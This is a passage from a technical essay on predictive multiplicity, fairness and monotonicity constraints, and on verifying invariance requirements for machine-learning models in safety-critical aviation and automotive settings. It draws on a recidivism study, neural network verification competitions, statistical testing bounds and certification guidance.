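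This could not happen with a fixed loss threshold. A tolerance wide enough to admit both new classifiers would have admitted them before the constraint was added, so they would already have disagreed about these people. A tolerance too narrow for them would leave no models under the constraint. Long and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the fairness constraint, which excludes the middle of a range and keeps both ends. Requiring w2 = 0 in a linear model leaves no such gap, but an invariance requirement on a neural network may leave one.

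They also trained ten classifiers with different seeds and compared them before and after applying several fairness interventions, which are methods for equalizing error rates between groups. On Brazilian college entrance exams, the gap in error rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the interventions, scores became more consistent across the ten classifiers for about half of the students and much less consistent for the other half. In a second dataset on student performance, predictions for about 20% of students became comparable to a coin flip.

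Part of this increase may come from using the standard deviation of scores as the measure. Some interventions output only 0 or 1, and Long and colleagues note that corrected models tend to have scores near those extremes. Two models with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 have a standard deviation of 0.014. If an intervention turns those scores into decisions of 0 and 1, the standard deviation rises to 0.71, although the models already disagreed about the person. Models with loose and tight fairness limits were also about equally inconsistent, and with a third intervention, the models agreed on 90% of students. The experiment therefore shows that a constrained training method can produce less consistent scores, but not that the fairness requirement itself was the cause.

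### Changing the data instead of the model

Augmentation works through the training data, so results on data changes are relevant to it too. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) compares datasets that differ in a single example. Suppose two datasets of 100 examples share 99 of them, and the remaining example is easy in the first dataset and hard in the second. A model counts as good on a dataset if it makes at most ten mistakes. A model that makes ten mistakes on the shared examples, gets the easy example right and gets the hard one wrong is good on the first dataset but not on the second. If every good model does at least as badly on the hard example as on the easy one, the set of good models for the second dataset is a subset of the set for the first.

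Earlier research found that noisier tasks have more multiplicity, but the results don't conflict, because the threshold in that research moved with the difficulty of the task. The proof covers one changed example, and the extension to many is a conjecture supported by experiments. When the team chose which new examples to label, harder datasets generally had lower ambiguity, though for random forests the correlation was sometimes close to zero. Changing the method for filling in missing values raised the ambiguity of an income predictor from 14% to 24%.

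Transformed copies are often harder to classify than the originals, so the same reasoning suggests that augmentation shrinks the set if the developer keeps the old loss threshold. But a smaller set is an improvement only if the models it removes are wrong, and mislabeled data would shrink the set too. Flipping the label of an example that every good model gets right adds one mistake to each model's total, so enough flipped labels would leave no good models and therefore no disagreement.

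### Listing every model, or sampling some

Researchers can compute the complete Rashomon set for only a few kinds of model. For linear regression, it is the ball or ellipse described above. For linear classifiers, an optimization program can check, for each input, whether a model within the tolerance reverses the decision. For small decision trees, *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes an algorithm by Xin and colleagues that lists every member. The algorithm skips large families of trees after proving that they contain no good model. For instance, if one finished branch already makes more mistakes than the threshold allows, every tree with that branch also exceeds the threshold.

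Neural networks have too many possible weights for this, so researchers collect a sample in one of three ways:

- They retrain the network with different seeds and discard the models whose loss is above the threshold.
- They take a trained network and adjust its weights to push the score for one input towards each class in turn, stopping when the loss reaches the threshold.
- They switch off random parts of a trained network, a technique known as dropout, and keep the versions that are still accurate enough. The dropout paper reports that this is 20 to 5,000 times faster than the alternatives.

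Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) write in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that retraining with varied seeds, settings or data is the only approach that works for every class of model.

A sample can't contain a more extreme model than the full set does, so it understates ambiguity, the range of scores and every other monotonic measure. In the two-feature example, if ten models were drawn uniformly from the unconstrained strip, their scores at (1, −1) would span about 6.5 on average, instead of the full set's 8.2. Training doesn't sample uniformly, and if every run started with weights near zero, the measured span would be almost nothing. Varying a method's settings also generally reaches only some of the good models, as Ewald and colleagues point out.

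This matters even more when comparing the span with and without the constraint. With starting weights near zero, both measured spans at (1, −1) would be close to zero, and a true reduction from 8.2 to 0.2 would go unnoticed. A constraint that made training less stable could appear to increase multiplicity even though the full set shrank. Both measured spans are underestimates by unknown amounts, so the difference between them could be too large or too small.

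### The recidivism study

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a person will return to prison after release. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases to train monotonic scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features. No feature could have negative points, so an adverse indicator could never lower the risk score and progress in rehabilitation could never raise it.

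For each of ten seeds, a first search found an accurate model. A second search, limited to models within one percentage point of its loss, sought those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This produced 78 models. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The points for individual features varied widely between models, so the models were not near-copies. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

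To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest agreement that a pool's error rate allows. For a large pool with average error rate L, it is about

1 − 2L(1 − L)

The pool reaches this minimum when the models' mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across the people. The accurate models from the first search were wrong about 35% of the time on the test data. If the pool had the same error rate, agreement could have been as low as 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

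Singh and Castillo suggest that the monotonicity and fairness requirements may have contributed to this agreement, but they report no pool without those requirements. The models in their pool conflicted on about 30% of people, compared with the 44% ambiguity for rearrest mentioned above, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requirements because the people, the labels and the model classes also differ. The 44% also comes from an exact search, whereas the 30% comes from a sample of at most ten models per seed, which a solver found before finishing its search. The complete set could contain models that disagree about many more people.

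When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score that any model in the pool gives. Compared with the average accurate model from the first search, this policy reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% of people who did not return to prison, but raised the share of returning prisoners it missed from 17% to 31%. They defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant.

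### Agreement without a requirement

Developers can also reduce disagreement without adding any requirement. Long and colleagues averaged the scores of several fairness-corrected models. Averaging 30 models made scores on the exam dataset about as consistent as they were before the fairness correction, and 17 were enough on the other student dataset. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, find pairs of models that disagree on validation data and correct the one that is less accurate there. This often brought disagreement close to zero while keeping accuracy competitive. Correcting labels that none of the good models could predict did not reliably reduce disagreement by itself.

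These methods can't supply the missing information in the two-feature example. The models (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree on every validation example, so the pairwise method has nothing to correct. Averages of many models with random starting weights centered on zero do agree at (1, −1), but they predict 0 instead of the intended 1.

### The missing experiment

Direct comparisons of constrained and unconstrained Rashomon sets seem to be rare. The fairness experiments by Long and colleagues come closest, but they concern error rates between groups rather than invariance or monotonicity, and sample only ten models at a time. The prostate-cancer study described earlier is a good starting point because its team trained models with and without monotonicity constraints on the same random samples. Comparing those models' predictions for each patient would show whether the constraints made them more consistent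 as well as equally accurate.

A more decisive experiment would use small trees or linear classifiers, for which researchers can search the whole set. They would set the loss threshold relative to the best unconstrained model and apply it to both the constrained and unconstrained sets, then repeat the comparison with a threshold relative to the best constrained model. In the recidivism study, this would mean allowing negative points, keeping everything else the same, and checking for each person whether any model within the tolerance reverses the prediction. Singh and Castillo leave this kind of individual check to future work. Their solver ran for four hours per seed without completing the first search, so a random sample of a hundred people might be a realistic start.

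The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of models. Ordinary test cases might show no benefit, as at (1, 1). The researchers would also need cases where the usual correlations between features don't hold, such as a patient with an advanced tumor but otherwise excellent test results, or records from a hospital with different routines.

The experiment also needs a control, because a false constraint can shrink the set as much as a true one. In the two-feature example, the wrong requirement, w1 = 0, reduces the span at (1, −1) to 0.2, as does the correct one, w2 = 0. The researchers could also impose a wrong constraint of similar strength, for example by reversing the direction of some features, and compare the accuracy of the models that satisfy each constraint on labeled data from a new environment.

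## Whether a stated invariance is a requirement that can be verified

A false constraint can make models agree as well as a true one, so agreement gives a safety assessor little reason to accept any of them. The assessor, such as a regulator's engineer, usually receives one trained model and a set of written claims about it. The argument for accepting an invariance as one of those claims has four premises:

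1. The invariance is precise enough for someone to check.
2. Its transformation represents a change that will really occur.
3. Someone can show that the model satisfies it.
4. Satisfying it makes a hazard less likely.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A mathematician could prove that a detector ignores a kind of fog that never forms.

### Precise but not sufficient

A full invariance requirement specifies the inputs S, the range of transformations R and the tolerance ε. Two assessors who apply it to the same images should reach the same verdict, whereas they could disagree about whether a system meets the requirement "the system shall be robust".

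The main objection is that S can be hard to define formally. People can usually tell whether a photograph shows a dry rural road in daylight, but no formula separates such photographs from all other grids of pixels. The requirement is therefore precise enough to test on sampled photographs, but not to prove for every image in S. Sensor readings are easier, because engineers can define S by a minimum and maximum value for each sensor.

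Precision doesn't exclude useless models either. A network that estimates 500 hours of remaining life for every engine part satisfies every invariance. An accuracy requirement must therefore accompany the invariance, and the same model must meet both. If the transformation leaves the right answer y unchanged, then

|f(Tx) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + |f(Tx) − f(x)|

If an estimate is within 20 hours of the truth and the transformation changes it by at most 5 hours, the new estimate is within 25 hours of the truth. Only the 20-hour bound requires labeled data to check.

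### Whether the transformation is the real change

A transformation usually changes one condition and holds the rest fixed, but real conditions change together. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. They consider many such links almost impossible to define in advance, and propose deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data instead. Recordings can show which combinations of conditions occur, though rare combinations may be missing.

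Another reply is to learn the transformation from data as well. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual contest between programs that try to prove or refute properties of neural networks. One task joins two networks, the first of which distorts a handwritten digit in a way learned from examples, while the second classifies the result. A proof about the combined network covers every distortion that the first network produces within the stated range. The objection then applies to the first network, which may not produce the distortions that occur in practice.

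The gap is wide in the contest's language task, where classifiers have to recognize, for example, that a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The task's designers generated variations of each question, with typing errors and different wording, and converted each variation into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each question's points and required the classifier to give the same answer everywhere inside it. The best programs proved 418 of the 1,080 requirements and refuted the other 662. But a refutation may concern a point that no sentence produces, and a proof doesn't cover a new paraphrase, which may fall outside the box.

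Only samples of the real change can test whether an artificial change is a good substitute for it. If a detector misses 2% more pedestrians in artificial fog and 9% more in real fog, the artificial fog is a poor substitute, no matter how rigorous the proof about the artificial fog is.

### Proof by construction

The simplest way to show that a model satisfies an invariance is to build the invariance into its architecture. For example, a network that averages its outputs over the four quarter-turns of an image is invariant to quarter-turns for every input, so an assessor only has to inspect the design. But this works only for invariances that the architecture can encode, and nobody knows how to build a layer that is invariant to fog or a pedestrian's clothes.

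A design that is exactly invariant in theory may not be exactly invariant on a computer, because computers round their results. Rounding means that (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), as Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) note in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. Rotating the image changes the order in which the network adds its four outputs, so the average may change in the last digits. The requirement therefore needs a small tolerance.

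The model on board an aircraft may also differ from the one that engineers verified, for instance because the onboard computer stores numbers less precisely. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than η, the onboard model's deviation under the transformation can exceed the verified model's by at most 2η. If engineers have proved a deviation of at most 0.040 and the tolerance is 0.050, η can be at most 0.005. Valot and colleagues propose similar error budgets for accuracy measures, but they define the difference between the models over a dataset, so the resulting bound may not hold for other inputs.

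### Proving a property of a trained network

When the design doesn't guarantee the invariance, a verification program may still prove it from the trained weights. Suppose that an assessor wants to know whether a car detector keeps its answer for one photograph under every rotation of up to r degrees. Testing angles one at a time can't cover them all, so the program works with ranges:

1. It finds the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes over all the rotations.
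2. From these it calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer can take, and continues layer by layer to the output.
3. If the lowest possible "car" score is still positive, the detector gives the right answer for every rotation in the range.
4. Otherwise the program divides the ranges into smaller ones and repeats the calculation, while also searching for an actual violation.

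For example, let the image have two pixels, p1 and p2, which both range from 0.4 to 0.6 as it rotates. The network calculates

h1 = max(0, 2·p1 − 0.8)
h2 = max(0, p1 + p2 − 0.8)
score = 0.35 + h1 − h2

Both h1 and h2 range from 0 to 0.4, so the lowest score seems to be 0.35 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.05, and the proof fails. This estimate is too low because h1 is 0 only when p1 is 0.4, and h2 is 0.4 only when p1 is 0.6. If the program splits the range of p1 at 0.5, the lower half gives a score of at least 0.05 and the upper half at least 0.15, which proves the property.

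Better programs also track how the neurons depend on the same pixels. Here h1 − h2 equals p1 − p2 throughout the range, so a program can prove without any splitting that the score is at least 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. The most successful programs in the 2026 contest combine both techniques.

The program can check a monotonic shift in much the same way. Suppose that a rise in vibration should never increase a part's estimated remaining life, and that the network estimates 100 hours at the current reading. The program calculates the highest estimate for any reading up to 20% above the current one. If that is no more than 100 hours, no shift in the range raises the estimate above its starting value. But the estimate could still fall to 80 hours at a 10% shift and climb back to 95 at 20%. To rule this out, the program has to compare every pair of readings in the range, which means analyzing two copies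 of the network at once. Until 2026, the contest's standard format for properties could not express a comparison between two runs of the same network.

### Why most proofs hold only around chosen inputs

Fixing one photograph makes f(x) a known number, removes the need to describe all of S, and keeps the ranges narrow. Wide ranges give loose bounds, and splitting them quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each input's range in two gives 64 boxes for 6 inputs but about 10¹²⁰ for 400.

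Ladner and colleagues' results illustrate the tradeoff. For each of four tasks, the table gives the largest number of properties that any single program settled.

| Task | Inputs covered by each proof | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects as the camera moves | One view and very small movements | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Classifying distorted digits | One digit and a range of learned distortions | 64 | 8 | 72 |
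| Estimating remaining life | Mostly readings around one test point | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| Certifying that a controller is safe | The whole bounded range of two to six inputs | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The camera task covers rotations of, for example, 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering 15 degrees in either direction with intervals of that size would take 60,000 proofs for each view. The pixel ranges also let every pixel vary separately, so a refutation may rely on an image that no camera movement produces. In the two-pixel example, a rotation might only move brightness from one pixel to the other, but the ranges include an image in which both pixels are at 0.6.

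An assessor also has to trust the program that produces the proof. In the 2026 contest, the fourth-place program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. One program reported proofs for all 200 properties in a set about small vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. The task's designers had removed cases with easily found violations, so the contest was unlikely to expose a false proof in this set. Programs are also becoming easier to write. A team used the coding tool Claude Code to produce the second-place program in two months, and it had no penalized answers. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every program to output proofs that others can check.

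### The remaining-useful-life network

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, supplied the contest's most realistic example of an industrial requirement. Its three networks estimate how long a mechanical part will last, which helps airlines schedule maintenance and could inform pilots during a flight. The networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 weights, and each takes as input 400 to 800 sensor readings from successive moments.

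Collins proposed three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** when between 2 and 16 inputs near a test point change by up to 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay within set limits.
- **Monotonicity:** shifts of 5% to 20% from a test point must move the estimate in the right direction or leave it alone.
- **If-then rules:** when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a corresponding range.

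Only the robustness property is an invariance. A network with a constant output would satisfy the first two kinds of property, but it would fail two if-then rules that require different estimates. So the rules partly serve as an accuracy requirement.

In the 2025 contest, six of the seven programs entered for this task settled all 62 properties, proving 39 and refuting 23, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, seven programs settled all 62, with 45 proofs and 17 refutations. A script picks the test points at random and can produce a different set each year, so the change doesn't mean that the networks improved.

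These results support the third premise for networks of this size, because several independent programs reached a definite answer on every property within the time limit. The check is also worth making, since the networks violated between a quarter and two fifths of the properties. The published totals don't separate the three kinds of property, so it is unclear how often the networks violated monotonicity.

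The robustness proofs are narrow, however. Even for the smallest number of inputs, 16 of them are only 4%, so the proofs don't cover a fault that shifts every sensor at once. Collins also varied the size of the changes to produce properties of different kinds and difficulty. A failure at 40% would matter for safety only if a hazard analysis had led to that number.

In another 2026 task with the same problem, four programs refuted all 50 monotonicity properties of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The contest report does not describe the properties, so readers can't judge whether the networks should have satisfied them.

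### What 3,000 trials without a failure mean

Testing works for any model and any transformation that testers can apply or photograph. Suppose that a tester picks 3,000 images at random, applies a random rotation to each, and finds no change in output beyond the tolerance. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

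If the failure rate were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A single failure would raise that bound to 0.16%. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose the angles were spread evenly between −15 and 15 degrees and the model always fails beyond 14.99 degrees in either direction. Those angles make up 0.067% of the range, and there is a 14% chance that all 3,000 trials would miss them. But with a camera mounted at 15 degrees, the model would fail every time.

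The trials must also be independent. If the tester rotates 100 photographs 30 times each, the 3,000 results give good information about angles but little about new photographs. Even if the model passes every trial, the share of photographs on which it would fail such a test could still be 3%. The calculation is also invalid if developers retrain the model after a failure and repeat the same trials.

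Testers can search for violations instead of sampling at random. SobolBox, a program in the contest, runs a network on many inputs and searches near those with the most extreme outputs. On the remaining-life networks, it found all 17 violations in 2026 but only 15 of 23 in 2025. In the language task, it found 203 of 662. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no violation exists.

The evidence needed depends on how the requirement is worded. Random trials can directly test a requirement that allows an output to change in 3% of cases, but a requirement that must hold for every input in S needs a proof. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière draws the same contrast for a model's error on new data, between statistical bounds, which come with a confidence level, and the formal approach that Collins presents, which gives a mathematical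 guarantee.

### Evidence from inside the model

Neither proof nor testing shows why a model gives stable answers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) study a model that finds the corners of a runway in a picture taken during approach. They argue that test results alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned a general method from one that relies on spurious correlations.

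They decomposed the model's internal activations into 512 recurring patterns and compared each pattern's activity on images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They classed a pattern as content if its activity was similar across all four sources, and as style otherwise. The final layer placed almost all of its weight on content patterns. They also built a monitor that warns when an image activates too few useful patterns, so that the system can discard the prediction.

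This is an invariance across environments, so it has the same weakness as invariant risk minimization. A pattern may be stable in all four sources and change in a fifth, and none of the four is a camera on a real aircraft. The evidence could support a test or a proof, but it doesn't bound how much the output can change.

### Whether satisfying it lowers a hazard

When haze is the danger, an invariance requirement arguably has two advantages over simply requiring accuracy in haze. It needs fewer labels, since testers can compare outputs on the same scene with and without artificial haze. It can also reveal failures that don't show up in average accuracy.

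*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft on the ground that uses a camera and a neural network to detect "no entry" signs and warn the crew. The system looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. The safety assessment limits the probability of missing a sign to 0.0002, based on the severity of a missed warning.

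Suppose the system needs to detect the sign in at least six of 12 images, and the network misses it in 10% of images, independently. The probability of seven or more misses is about 0.005%, well within the limit. Now suppose haze occurs on 1% of approaches and makes the network miss the sign in all 12 images. The network's average miss rate could still be 10%, but the system would miss about 1% of signs, fifty times the limit.

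The same numbers give a tolerance for haze. Failures in clear air use 0.00005 of the 0.0002 limit, leaving 0.00015 for haze. Since haze occurs on 1% of approaches, it may cause the system to lose at most 0.00015/0.01 = 1.5% of the signs it would otherwise confirm. About 200 independent approaches in haze without a lost sign would support this bound with 95% confidence.

The calculation depends on how often haze occurs. Pai defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so the same model has different failure probabilities at different airports. The requirement would reduce no risk at an airport without haze, while the tolerance would have to be ten times stricter at an airport with haze on 10% of approaches.

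### What current guidance asks for

*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), presents a joint project with Collins Aerospace on using formal methods in learning assurance, EASA's term for showing that a trained model is fit for its purpose. According to slides by Collins Aerospace (2023), the report dates from April 2023 and its practical case is estimating remaining useful life. One of the project's goals was to propose formal methods as an anticipated way to meet key certification objectives.

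According to Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, EASA's concept paper and a draft industry standard both set high-level objectives that require developers to verify properties such as stability, generalization, performance and robustness. Stability usually means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. The Collins slides describe robustness as the response to inputs near the boundary of the ODD. Neither the concept paper nor the draft standard prescribes a method, and both cover only systems whose failure would have Minor or Major effects, the least critical categories. Pai adds that the available guidance doesn't explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety objective.

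SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, are writing the industry standard together, so it has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) indicates that the draft covers the use of formal methods. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date seems to have slipped, since Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, mention an event of September 2026 but still describe the standard as in development.

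Grosvenor and colleagues also cite a 2026 EASA text, grouping it with other aviation frameworks in which an independently designed monitor checks a learned component's actions against fixed limits. Their company sells a system built on this principle, so they have an interest in reading the text this way. If they are right, a proof about the model would supplement the check during operation.

For road vehicles, the relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence. Its list of variations mentioned earlier, such as size and age, concerns the training and test data, not the model. A detector could be trained on people of every size and still miss children more often than adults.

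None of these accounts presents an invariance as a separate requirement. The nearest categories are stability and robustness, which the aviation documents let developers define and measure themselves. A developer could therefore express a robustness objective as a measurable invariance, but would have to justify its range and tolerance separately, as with the haze calculation for the sign detector.
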